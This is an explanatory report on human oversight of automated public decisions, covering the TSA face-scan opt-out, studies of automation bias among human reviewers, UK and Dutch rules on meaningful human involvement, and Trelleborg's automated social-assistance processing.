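600 ÷ 40 = 15 weeks for the next person in the queue.

Human review of every case can also be slow. In December 2022, Michigan's agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had not made payments in nearly 80 percent of them, according to an auditor's report covered by Michigan Capitol Confidential. The pandemic had brought a surge of claims, so ending automatic findings may not have caused the delay. But the backlog suggests that payments can be delayed when a law requires people to investigate and there are far more cases than they can handle.

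The objection about fairness is harder to answer. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for arrangements in which elites get human attention while everyone else gets an automated approximation. A public opt-out is free, but it still favours people who read notices, know what to ask for and can wait.

Appeals favour confident and well-informed people too, and they make the poorest claimants wait after their payments have stopped. An agency can reduce that harm by continuing payments until someone has reviewed the case. It can do much less for people who don't opt out because they can't go without money while they wait for a human decision, unless it hires enough caseworkers to keep the wait short.

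## What happens when travellers decline the TSA face scan?

Travellers who decline the face scan at a US airport checkpoint can have an officer compare their face with their identity document by eye instead. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, promises that declining takes no longer and that nobody loses their place in line. The officer is already at the desk, whereas people who opted out at the imaginary benefits agency could wait 15 weeks. Even so, officers have argued with some travellers, made them wait or photographed them before they could object.

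### At the document desk

Buolamwini, Raman and Dean (2025), in *Comply to Fly?*, describe how the ordinary check works. They wrote for the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group that wants TSA to halt its use of face recognition, but this part of their account is not in dispute:

1. The traveller presents a driving licence, passport or other identity document, which a device reads.
2. The officer has the traveller stand in front of a camera, which takes a live photograph.
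3. Software converts the live photograph and the document's photograph into faceprints, which are mathematical representations of a face, and measures how similar they are.
4. If they are similar enough, the software confirms the traveller's identity. If not, the officer may repeat the scan, check the traveller's identity manually or require extra screening.

At worst, a traveller whom the software wrongly rejects cannot get to the gate.

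Travellers can decline the scan by telling the officer before the camera takes the photograph. They could still do so in late November 2026, according to Engadget's *You don't have to let TSA scan your face*. One traveller in Las Vegas told the Algorithmic Justice League that he scanned his licence, stood to one side of the camera and said he would like to opt out. The officer replied, "That's fine, you just have to tell me," looked at the licence and let him pass.

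The device had still read his licence, so the officer took over only the face comparison. If the whole device failed, officers would also have to check for themselves whether each document was genuine.

Customs and Border Protection runs separate face scans for international travel, with different rules, as The BL:UF's *TSA's Face Scan Is Optional* explains.

### The lane that people have to join

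TSA also has a faster system called PreCheck Touchless ID. To use it, travellers must belong to PreCheck, TSA's expedited screening programme, add a passport to their airline profile and opt in before checking in for the flight. At the checkpoint they show only their face. Software compares it with a gallery of photographs that passengers previously gave the government, such as passport photos, according to The Spokesman-Review's *TSA's faster PreCheck lane is expanding to more airports*.

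Searching a gallery of photographs is riskier than comparing a face with one document because the software can match the traveller to somebody else, and this becomes more likely as the gallery grows.

The defaults also differ. Travellers who say nothing at the ordinary desk get a face scan, whereas PreCheck members use Touchless ID only if they opt in, so they can avoid it without challenging an officer in front of a queue.

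The opt-in lanes spread from a few major hubs to more than 60 airports within a few months in 2026. The Points Guy's *TSA PreCheck Touchless ID is now live at more than 60 airports* advises passengers to bring identity documents anyway, partly because its writer had often found the technology out of service. The fallback is the ordinary document check, which works only if passengers still carry documents, because the officer needs something to compare their faces with.

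### The oversight board's staff report

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, began examining face recognition in aviation in 2019, and its staff published a report on TSA in May 2025. Buolamwini and colleagues, citing the report, write that TSA by then had more than 2,100 face recognition devices at over 250 airports and planned to reach more than 430 airports. Only 16 airports had used the technology when a group of senators objected to it in 2023.

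The software rarely rejects a genuine traveller. Among the groups for which the board's staff gave error rates, West African travellers were wrongly rejected most often, at a rate of 0.21 percent. That was 1.09 times the average, so the average was about 0.19 percent. These rates are for the algorithm, which may perform worse at a busy checkpoint.

The gap between groups was much wider for false positives, in which the software mistakes one person for another. The false positive rate for West African women aged 65 and over was 5.36 times the rate for Central American males aged 12 to 20. The ratio alone does not show how common these mistakes are. They also cause a different kind of harm, because they benefit an impostor.

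The board's staff found that TSA's notices about the scan were inconsistent and recommended better ones. They also recommended keeping the scan voluntary, according to EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025). Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of Congressional push for TSA biometrics reform* reports that the staff believe any further expansion should wait until someone has determined that its benefits outweigh the added risks to privacy and civil liberties.

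The board's staff counted 97 complaints to TSA that mentioned face recognition between May 2023 and February 2024. TSA receives about 2,000 reports a day from the public, so roughly one in 6,000 mentioned the scans. This count may understate dissatisfaction, because TSA's complaint system had no category for face recognition and travellers had to raise the subject themselves. People who never learned that they could decline also had no reason to complain about being denied that choice.

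### What 420 travellers reported

The Algorithmic Justice League asked travellers to describe their experiences in an online survey. Buolamwini and colleagues analysed 420 responses about trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and early June 2025.

The respondents chose to take part, and many heard about the survey from a campaign that also told them they could opt out. Forty-nine of the responses came from Boston, where the group is based. The percentages therefore can't be applied to travellers in general. People who had an unpleasant encounter were probably more likely to respond, which would make bad treatment look more common than it is. But campaign supporters were also more likely to know about the opt-out, so the survey may understate how many ordinary travellers have never heard of the option.

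Of the 237 respondents who asked to opt out, 195 (82 percent) succeeded, 29 failed, and 13 were unsure whether they had succeeded. Officers honoured most requests even though this group probably contained an unusual number of dissatisfied people.

Another 174 respondents did not ask. Only eight of them simply answered that they had made no request. The rest gave reasons:

- 83 did not know they could opt out.
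- 48 had their faces scanned before they had a chance to ask.
- 35 were uncomfortable about asking or feared the consequences.

More staff would not solve these problems, because an officer who can compare a face with a passport doesn't help a traveller who doesn't know to ask for this check.

Reports of the survey have used several figures for how little travellers were told, and the figures measure different things:

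| What respondents reported | Number | Share of 420 |
|---|---|---|
| No officer told them they could opt out | 416 | 99% |
| They received no clear information about the programme | 311 | 74% |
| They saw no sign about opting out | 233 | 55.5% |
| They mentioned not knowing that they could opt out | 95 | 23% |

Some signs were unhelpful, so more respondents lacked clear information than saw no sign at all. Of the 187 who saw a sign, 90 still said they had received no clear information. A traveller in San Francisco described dozens of screens around the queue, none of which mentioned the opt-out. The opt-out notice was on a letter-size sheet that people could read only from right in front of the scanner.

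The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) states that half of travellers did not report seeing signs, which loosely matches the 55.5 percent. Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025) makes a more serious mistake, attributing to Buolamwini the claim that 74 percent of respondents were unaware they could opt out. That cannot be right, because 237 of the 420 respondents asked to opt out, so at most 183, or 44 percent, could have been unaware.

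Of the 192 people who chose to describe how officers treated them, 130 reported negative treatment. Engadget presents this as 67 percent of all travellers having "negative treatment" as a result of opting out. However, people whom an officer politely waved through may have seen nothing worth describing. If all 130 had asked to opt out, they would be 55 percent of the 237 who asked.

The individual accounts are still troubling. Officers gave 23 respondents false information, including that the scan was mandatory or that the police would be called. One traveller was told that it had been mandatory "since January 1st" and was scanned despite repeating that they did not consent. Another 27 respondents said officers pulled them aside for extra manual screening after they opted out, despite TSA's promise that declining takes no longer. In one case, the delay contributed to a missed flight.

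A refusal in Las Vegas went badly in the same month as the easy one. A different officer there closed her lane, took the traveller's documents away for five minutes and then studied them for five more. She said she had to verify everything manually and suggested allowing the photograph next time. Both officers worked for the same agency under the same policy, which suggests that the officer's attitude matters a great deal.

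A traveller who declined the scan in San Francisco complained of extreme rudeness and missing equipment. The officer sent the traveller to a colleague because he lacked the "right tool", which the traveller did not identify. The colleague didn't have it either, and the traveller waited about ten minutes while staff fetched one. Trained officers were on hand but could not provide the alternative promptly because they lacked a tool that TSA could presumably have kept at the desk.

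### What the opt-out rests on now

The scan remains optional mainly because of TSA's own policy. M-24-10's general opt-out is no longer in force, and M-25-21 keeps an opt-out only for exempt pilot programs.

TSA has considered the face scan programme fully operational since March 2024, according to Buolamwini and colleagues, although Engadget still calls it a pilot. Even if it were a pilot, a system at more than 250 airports would be hard to describe as limited in scale, so TSA could not easily rely on the pilot exemption, nor could travellers easily rely on the opt-out that comes with it.

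The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, also had its own rules on face recognition, Directive 026-11. The department removed the directive from its website in February 2025 without saying whether it still applied. The oversight board's staff asked the department to clarify this publicly. According to EPIC, they also found that the department's chief privacy officer had not carried out a privacy review of TSA's programme that the directive required. The department therefore did not fully follow the directive even when it was clearly in force.

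Senators and representatives from both parties introduced the Traveler Privacy Protection Act to limit the programme in May 2025, the day before the staff report came out. Senator Jeff Merkley, one of the bill's sponsors, claimed in a summary that TSA planned to "eventually make it mandatory", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Merkley was campaigning for the bill, so his claim is not proof of TSA's intentions. But in its 2018 biometrics plan, TSA did envisage face recognition as the default way to identify travellers.

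The bill does not appear to have become law. The BL:UF, a small news outlet, reported at the end of August 2026 that Congress had been trying to pause the programme since 2023 and had not done so. Travellers could still decline three months later, but TSA could narrow the opt-out by changing its own policy. If an officer refuses a traveller's request to opt out, the traveller can cite little except that policy.

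### Why an officer can still take over

The checkpoint has kept its manual capacity because the officer who operates the camera also compares travellers' faces with their identity documents by eye. That officer can see both the traveller and the document, and can let the traveller through. By contrast, Colorado's hotline staff could not see claimants' files, and Australia's aged-care assessors cannot change a result they think is wrong.

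The work is also short. The oversight board's staff gave a time of 22.8 seconds per check. Suppose that a comparison by eye takes ten seconds longer, which is an invented figure:

- With the scan, one officer checks 3,600 ÷ 22.8 = 158 travellers an hour.
- By eye, one officer checks 3,600 ÷ 32.8 = 110 travellers an hour.
- To keep up without the scan, TSA would need 158 ÷ 110 = 1.44 times as many officers at the desks.

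If every traveller declined, finding 44 percent more officers on a busy morning would be difficult, but the hypothetical benefits agency would need a much larger increase, from 15 caseworkers to 100. If only one traveller in 20 declined, the average check would take half a second longer. On these assumptions, an officer who complains that a traveller is holding up the line by declining is mostly wrong, unless the officer argues about it for ten minutes, in which time the desk could have checked 26 people.

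This arrangement depends on TSA keeping an officer at each desk. In September 2026, Liang (2026), in *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel*, reported that TSA had new biometric e-gates. If an officer stands at every gate, little changes. Suppose instead that one officer supervises ten gates, each as fast as a desk with a camera:

Ten gates handling 158 travellers an hour each process 1,580 travellers an hour in total. The officer can check 110 of them by eye, or about 7 percent.

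A few people could still opt out, though they might have to wait for the officer. If the gates failed, 93 percent of that hour's travellers would have nobody to check them. TSA could truthfully advertise the same opt-out in both cases, even though it had lost most of its capacity for manual checks.

Staff shortages could have a similar effect without any new gates. A partial government shutdown in early 2026 led to long queues at many of the busiest airports, and The Points Guy recommended Touchless ID as one of the best ways around them. When the ordinary line is that slow, people who don't want the government to search a gallery for their face have to wait longer than those who accept it. More of them will probably sign up, and TSA may then see less need for officers at ordinary desks.

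Officers may also get out of practice at comparing faces by eye. At the average error rate, an officer who checks 158 travellers an hour for four hours would see only about one whom the software had wrongly rejected. Nearly all the officer's other comparisons by eye would be of people who decline the scan.

### Is the machine better at it?

TSA argues that the software is faster and more accurate than an officer. This is plausible, because officers get tired and it is hard to match a stranger to a small photograph that may be years old. TSA spokesman R. Carter Langston told The Spokesman-Review that passengers appreciate the speed of Touchless ID, because they show their face and the officer waves them through.

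Some of that speed has little to do with face recognition. The Spokesman-Review notes that the opt-in programme is new and requires people to sign up in advance, so the lanes may slow down as more travellers join. Langston was also describing a lane where nobody hands over a document. Travellers still present one at the ordinary desk, so the camera can save less time there.

In November 2024, twelve senators from both parties complained that TSA had given Congress no evidence that it needed face recognition to reduce waiting times or catch fraudulent documents. In the survey, 14 respondents worried that the programme made checks slower for people who opted out, and one thought it made checks faster. These are impressions from a group critical of the programme, so they are weak evidence about speed. Timing both kinds of check at the same desks would give much better evidence.

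Accuracy is harder to measure than speed. TSA can't learn from ordinary operations whether the software or an officer misses more impostors, because nobody records a mistake when an impostor gets through. Wrongful rejections are easier to detect because the honest traveller protests.

The oversight board's staff recommended testing how well both officers and machines detect impostors. People would present documents belonging to someone who looks like them, sometimes to an officer comparing faces by eye and sometimes to the camera. Because TSA would know the right answer each time, it could compare the two failure rates and identify officers who needed more training.

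If officers miss many more impostors than the camera does, impostors have a reason to decline the scan. TSA could give everyone who declines extra screening, but that would break its promise that declining won't delay travellers. Training officers to compare faces better would avoid the delay, and officers would also need that skill whenever the cameras stopped working.

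## Do human reviewers correct the machine?

Human reviewers correct some of a machine's mistakes, but they also approve mistakes they could have caught and sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. They seem to do best when they know the work and have evidence of their own. An agency can test how well its reviewers do, as the oversight board's staff proposed for TSA officers, but oversight rules seldom require this.

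Automation bias, which researchers first studied in settings such as aviation, takes two forms. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the system raised no alarm, as when a caseworker misses an allowance that the software left out. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a caseworker signs a recommended refusal even though the payslips in the file show that the claimant qualifies. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it came from a machine.

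### How a review becomes a formality

Suppose the imaginary benefits agency answers its critics by putting a person in charge of every automated claim. The software now only recommends an answer for its 1,700 claims a week, and five new reviewers approve or change each one:

5 × 30 hours = 150 hours, or 9,000 minutes, and 9,000 ÷ 1,700 = 5.3 minutes per claim.

Deciding a claim from the start takes 90 minutes. A reviewer with five minutes can read the recommendation and glance at the file, but probably can't call an employer.

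The reviewer also sees the software's answer first. If it recommends refusal because of undeclared wages, she will look for wages and may not notice that the claimant has a disabled child. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments on simulated court decisions in which judges, law students and laypeople gave more weight to risk after seeing a risk score. People often don't realise that the score has changed how they decide.

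Some reviewers see only a summary, not the records behind it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the observation that people may "rubber stamp" a decision because they lack the "time, context or skills" to make it properly. Reviewers may also follow the computer to avoid blame.

Rejecting an automated recommendation may take caseworkers more work than accepting it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a benefits tool whose entry in a public register of algorithms stresses that caseworkers have the final say. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the entry could not convey the conditions caseworkers work under. They might be short of time, and might have to justify any departure from Avola's recommendation in a report that quality-assurance staff would check. The participant was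 raising a possible problem rather than reporting observations of caseworkers at work.

The concern does have experimental support, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if the correction took extra effort. At the imaginary agency, a reviewer who spends 20 minutes writing up a disagreement uses the time allotted to nearly four other claims. The agency could remove this imbalance by asking reviewers for a sentence of reasons whether they agree or disagree with the system.

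### What the experiments found

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias, the tendency to defer to computers more than to other people. In experiments in the Netherlands, they gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and told some that an algorithm had made it and others that a human expert had. The 605 participants in the first study were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

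A second study, with 904 participants, gave the same result, but participants were also more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. It did not appear in a third study, of 1,345 civil servants, who also showed no automation bias. That study took place shortly after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination.

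These results are reassuring about computers in particular but less so about human review, because someone who trusts a computer and a colleague equally can still follow wrong advice from either.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether professionals resist a biased system. They first measured 500 people's effort on a task and trustworthiness in a game. They used the data to train two AI systems to recommend candidates, a generic one built for accuracy and another built to be fair with respect to gender and nationality. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to, some with a recommendation and some without.

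The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. The generic system favoured men and Germans, and it swayed the professionals' choices against women and Italians. Choices made with the fair system were less biased by gender, but the professionals' own biases still affected them. In interviews, participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

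This was a hard test, because discrimination is often visible only across many decisions. A reviewer who sees a man recommended over a woman can't tell from that one case whether the system is biased. An error in a benefit claim is often easier to spot, if the reviewer has the payslips.

Expertise seems to help reviewers avoid automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Of the nine, five recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave experts unfamiliar tasks, and three tested experts on their real work and found much weaker evidence of bias. These add up to ten, so the survey contains a counting error. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks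 that matched their jobs.

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines cases in which the tool displayed wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the details of the call, which probably helped them notice when a score made no sense.

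Michigan's fraud investigators are a less encouraging example, since later reviewers reversed 44 percent of their unappealed findings. Those reviewers knew that the software had accused many people wrongly, and their job was to look for mistakes. The investigators used the same logic trees as the software, which may explain their errors just as well as automation bias does.

### Green's case against oversight rules

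Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, read 41 laws, bills and other policy documents that deal with human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

Green argues that all three approaches fail because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. London police using live face recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces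 automation bias but does not eliminate it.

Part of the difficulty is the task itself. Agencies often buy software because they expect it to be more accurate than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. This can be harder than deciding the cases without it.

Green's second objection is that oversight rules make bad systems acceptable. He thinks officials who don't trust an algorithm to decide alone should improve it or stop using it. Adding a reviewer who can't catch its mistakes gives them false confidence and someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face-recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers who had handled the case. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

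Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead, in two stages:

1. The agency justifies the algorithm in writing. It has to show that the decision suits an algorithm, that the algorithm is reliable and, if people will oversee it, that experiments support the arrangement. It should test laypeople first and then practitioners, and plan to monitor reviewers after the launch.
2. The public or an elected body approves the report before the agency can use the algorithm. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval for surveillance technology.

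Under this scheme, people would by default make decisions that need a lot of discretion. A reliable algorithm could make simple decisions largely alone, because too much human involvement might make them worse. Green's proposal therefore might not preserve an agency's ability to decide claims by hand. The imaginary agency might prove that its software decides ordinary claims well, win approval and dismiss its five reviewers. That could be the right choice while the software works, but it would leave fewer people to take over if the software stopped.

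### Replies to Green

One reply is that there are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects oversight to fairness in three ways: a person can counter bias, be held accountable and bring empathy to a decision. Green's evidence mostly concerns bias. His answer on accountability is that he thinks the person held accountable will often be a junior official who didn't choose the system. Empathy is a better reason, but a reviewer with 5.3 minutes per claim has little time for it.

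*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) focuses less on the reviewer than on whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision. This view favours talking to claimants over checking their files, and claimants often know things that neither the software nor the reviewer does.

The evidence from expert staff is a more direct challenge. Much of the research Green cites asked people to predict behaviour, such as whether a defendant would be arrested again, and software may well be better at that. But many benefit claims depend on facts that someone can check. A reviewer can notice that a payslip belongs to somebody else without being a better forecaster than the software. Green acknowledges the Allegheny result and considers it an open question how much oversight could improve with better training and design.

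These replies weaken his claim that reviewers can't catch mistakes, at least in benefits cases, but they don't answer his objection that agencies rely on reviewers without testing them. Allegheny's staff did well, but that is weak evidence about reviewers at another agency who have less time and see fewer records.

### What regulators count as meaningful

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This test took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

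The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, explains the test in draft guidance. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out what the person involved should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have discretion and authority to change the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
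- take account of the relevant data and factors

The person should meet these criteria in every case, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because no person is involved in the unchecked decisions. If the imaginary agency's reviewers examined a tenth of the 1,700 claims, the other 1,530 would be solely automated. The ICO also wants organisations to record how a person took part.

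These criteria are demanding, but an agency has a reason to claim that it meets them. If its reviews are meaningful, claimants lose the special safeguards for automated decisions, including the right to human intervention. A superficial review that passes as meaningful could therefore leave claimants worse off than no review. The ICO also treats software that merely applies a simple rule as carrying out a decision a human has already made, so some benefits software that follows fixed rules might fall outside the safeguards.

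The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The guidance may change before it becomes final. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in 2026, ahead of a statutory code.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises the ICO's earlier advice that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. These reviewers' decisions might count as solely automated. Reviewers should also be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system.

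Public bodies commonly use software to pick people for officials to investigate. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that they can do this without a specific law if a person then makes a meaningful assessment. The public body must first investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination, and must reassess it periodically. The authority repeated these conditions on discrimination in a letter to the Dutch tax authority. The conditions make the test stricter than one that looks only at the reviewer, because an official can judge every selected case carefully while the software keeps selecting the wrong people.

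In *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens announced in July 2025 practical guidance for organisations setting up human reviews. The guidance aims to ensure thoughtful decisions and prevent unintentional exclusion or discrimination, according to the government's Digital Government in *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the authority's summary of responses to its consultation, records requests for clearer definitions, more practical examples and an explanation of the document's legal status. Some respondents suggested that an organisation's data protection officer could help supervise the reviews.

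### What an outsider could check

A journalist, auditor or member of parliament can't watch every review but can ask an agency for some figures:

| What to ask for | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overturn rate: the share of recommendations that reviewers change | Reviewers who never disagree | Good software also produces a low rate |
| Minutes per case | Too little time to read the file | A file may stay open while the reviewer is at lunch |
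| Results when reviewers decide before seeing the software's answer | How much the answer influences them | Reviewers and software can share the same mistake |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Whether they notice wrong recommendations | The planted errors may be too obvious |

The overturn rate is probably the easiest to obtain, but by itself a low one proves nothing. Imagine two offices that each review 1,700 recommendations and change 34 of them, or 2 percent:

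| | Office with good software | Office with poor software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 34 | 170 |
| Changes by reviewers | 34 | 34 |
| Changes that correct an error | 30 | 20 |
| Changes that create an error | 4 | 14 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 8 | 164 |

Reviewers in the first office miss four errors and introduce four new ones, while those in the second miss 150 and introduce 14. A high overturn rate can also be misleading, as when judges override good recommendations. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study followed a biased system as readily as a fair one, so their overturn rates would not have exposed the bias.

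Experiments face the same difficulty. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), which tests people on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often they agree with the AI. People may agree because they defer to the AI or because they think it is right, so it helps that the experiment also measures how accurate their decisions are.

Planted errors would separate the two offices. Suppose each agency slips 50 files with deliberately wrong recommendations into the reviewers' ordinary work, and removes them before any letter goes out. If reviewers catch these errors at the same rate as real ones:

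- The office with good software catches 30 of 34 errors, or 88 percent, so it should find about 44 of the 50.
- The office with poor software catches 20 of 170, or 12 percent, so it should find about six.

The second office can also use the test to estimate how many recommendations were wrong, including those its reviewers missed. If a senior caseworker has checked the reviewers' changes, the office knows that they made 20 genuine corrections. At a detection rate of 12 percent, that implies about 167 wrong recommendations, close to the true 170. The agency also has to count how often reviewers change correct recommendations, since someone who rejected everything would catch all 50 planted errors.

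Blind decisions measure the software's influence on reviewers. The agency could randomly choose 40 claims a week for caseworkers to decide without seeing a recommendation:

40 × 1.5 hours = 60 hours, which is the work of two caseworkers.

Suppose these caseworkers reach the same answer as the software 90 percent of the time, while reviewers who see its answer first agree with it 99 percent of the time. If the difference is too large to be chance, then either seeing the answer or having only 5.3 minutes to question it accounts for the extra nine points. Some of that influence may be good, because the software's answer may reflect something the caseworkers missed. A senior caseworker would have to examine the cases where the caseworkers and the software disagreed to find out which answers were right.

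Reviewers can also do a better job if they make their own decision before seeing the software's answer. Green counts this among the more promising ways to help people work with algorithms. It takes much longer than a five-minute check because the reviewer has to do the caseworker's job first.

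## What became of Trelleborg's caseworkers?

Trelleborg, a municipality of about 45,000 people in southern Sweden, began using software to decide some social assistance applications in 2017. After that, the number of caseworkers handling applications reportedly fell from eleven to three. Many caseworkers switched to helping people find jobs, but the main studies of the town do not establish whether the municipality dismissed anyone or whether it could go back to deciding every case by hand.

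### How the software handled a renewal

Swedish municipalities pay social assistance to people who cannot live on their income and other benefits. Recipients reapply every month. In Trelleborg, a caseworker processed each first application by hand, and the software handled the monthly renewals.

The payment covers a national norm and reasonable personal expenses, such as rent. Suppose the norm for a single adult is 4,500 kronor a month, her rent is 6,000 and she earns 7,500 (all invented figures). In simplified form:

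4,500 + 6,000 − 7,500 = 3,000 kronor of social assistance.

Trelleborg used robotic process automation for this work. To build the bot, the municipality had a caseworker filmed on the job and the same steps programmed. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022), in *Digital Discretion*, describe what the bot did, based mainly on interviews with politicians, managers and caseworkers:

1. It logged into the municipality's case system as a caseworker would and copied in the figures from the applicant's online form.
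2. It helped to check them against records from other agencies, such as social insurance.
3. It calculated what the applicant was entitled to.
4. It checked that the applicant had a current plan for finding work. Someone who could not work had to provide a certificate.
5. It approved the application or left the decision to a person.

In the fourth step, a caseworker specialising in jobs met applicants, often the day after they applied, and judged whether they were doing enough to find work. The bot only looked up the result.

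Applicants no longer had to send proof of their income and expenses, though the municipality normally checked one application in ten. This saved a lot of work but made some mistakes harder to find. According to Svensson's (2019) study of automation in Swedish municipalities, *Tekniken är den enkla biten* ("Technology is the easy part"), the bot stops and a person takes over if a wrong figure does not fit the form. If the figure does fit, the bot calculates the wrong amount, and staff find out only if they happen to check that application.

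If a recipient enters the wrong rent every month for six months and staff check a random 10 percent of applications, the chance that they check none of hers is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. In May 2019 Trelleborg began to require some documents, such as a rental contract, with new applications.

### Who refused an application

*Value positions viewed through the lens of automated decision-making*, an earlier study by Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, reports that caseworkers made refusals by hand in 2017. A manager told the researchers in 2018 that approvals were much easier to program. A refusal can have many possible reasons, and the municipality has to justify the one it gives.

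In their later study, Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen describe software that could also produce refusals, although that part was unfinished. Qualified caseworkers still reviewed complicated refusals and handled appeals. Help desk staff at the city hall explained how to appeal but would not write people's appeals for them, because they did not want to be responsible if an appeal failed.

It is less clear who signed the decisions that software made. The municipality's project leader argued in October 2018 that Trelleborg had no fully automated decisions, because an assigned official was formally accountable for each case. That official had not necessarily read the case, as is also true under the Australian laws that treat a system's decision as an official's own.

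The project leader had a better argument about the job plan, which a person did assess. But the person who judged an applicant's efforts to find work did not necessarily check her rent or wages. The municipality also counted some applications in its own statistics as handled entirely by software.

### About a third of the decisions

Two sets of municipal figures, both relayed by Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, show how much the software did:

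| Period | Software did at least part of the work | Software decided alone |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | About 70% of applications | 41% of those, or 29% of all applications |
| Municipal reports of 2017 and 2019 | 85% of online applications | 30% of online applications |

The second row leaves out people who applied on paper. About 75 percent of applications were made online in 2017, so if the bot handled only those, it decided 0.75 × 0.30 = 22.5 percent of all applications by itself. On either set of figures, people were involved in more than two thirds of decisions.

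The municipality also promoted its speed. It wanted to cut the time for a decision from about a week to one or two days, and it succeeded, but probably not mainly because of the bot, which began handling social assistance decisions only in the spring of 2017. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen cite a municipal report that 97 percent of applicants received a decision within a day in 2015. According to Trelleborg's entry in the innovation catalogue of the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, all applicants did in 2016.

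Caseworkers were therefore already deciding cases within a day. By then, the municipality had simplified the procedure by asking for fewer documents and, from September 2015, accepting online applications. Trelleborg could switch off the bot and return to manual decisions while keeping this simpler procedure.

### From eleven to three

The best-known staffing figure is the fall from eleven caseworkers to three. Eticas Foundation, which examines the social effects of algorithms, takes it from a 2019 report by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. Later accounts that repeat the figure may not independently confirm it.

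Taken at face value, it means that the municipality cut this group by 73 percent while the software decided less than a third of applications alone. Several other changes probably help to explain the gap:

- The bot collected information and did calculations in many cases that a person then decided.
- Caseworkers spent less time checking receipts and bank statements.
- More people stopped needing social assistance. About 450 did so in 2017, compared with about 168 five years earlier, and the municipality credited its wider job programme as well as automation.
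- The municipality moved social assistance from social services to its Labor Market Agency, where job-support staff did part of the assessment.

The last change makes the count especially hard to interpret. If job-support caseworkers assess applicants' efforts to find work, they are still doing part of the old job but might not be counted among the three, so the software did not necessarily replace eight people's work.

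The municipality presented automation as a way to free staff for more useful work. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen found some support for this, since many caseworkers could now concentrate on job support and civil servants reported having more time for difficult cases. But the researchers interviewed no recipients, and everyone they spoke to in Trelleborg helped run or oversee the system. Their account is good evidence of how the municipality used its staff, but weaker evidence of what recipients gained.

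The new work also required different skills. A presentation by the municipality, Schlyter (2018), contrasts a "social perspective", focused on the right to support, with a "labour market perspective", focused on self-sufficiency. Trelleborg chose the labour market perspective. A caseworker who spends several years coaching people for interviews may become very good at it but forget how to calculate an unusual housing cost.

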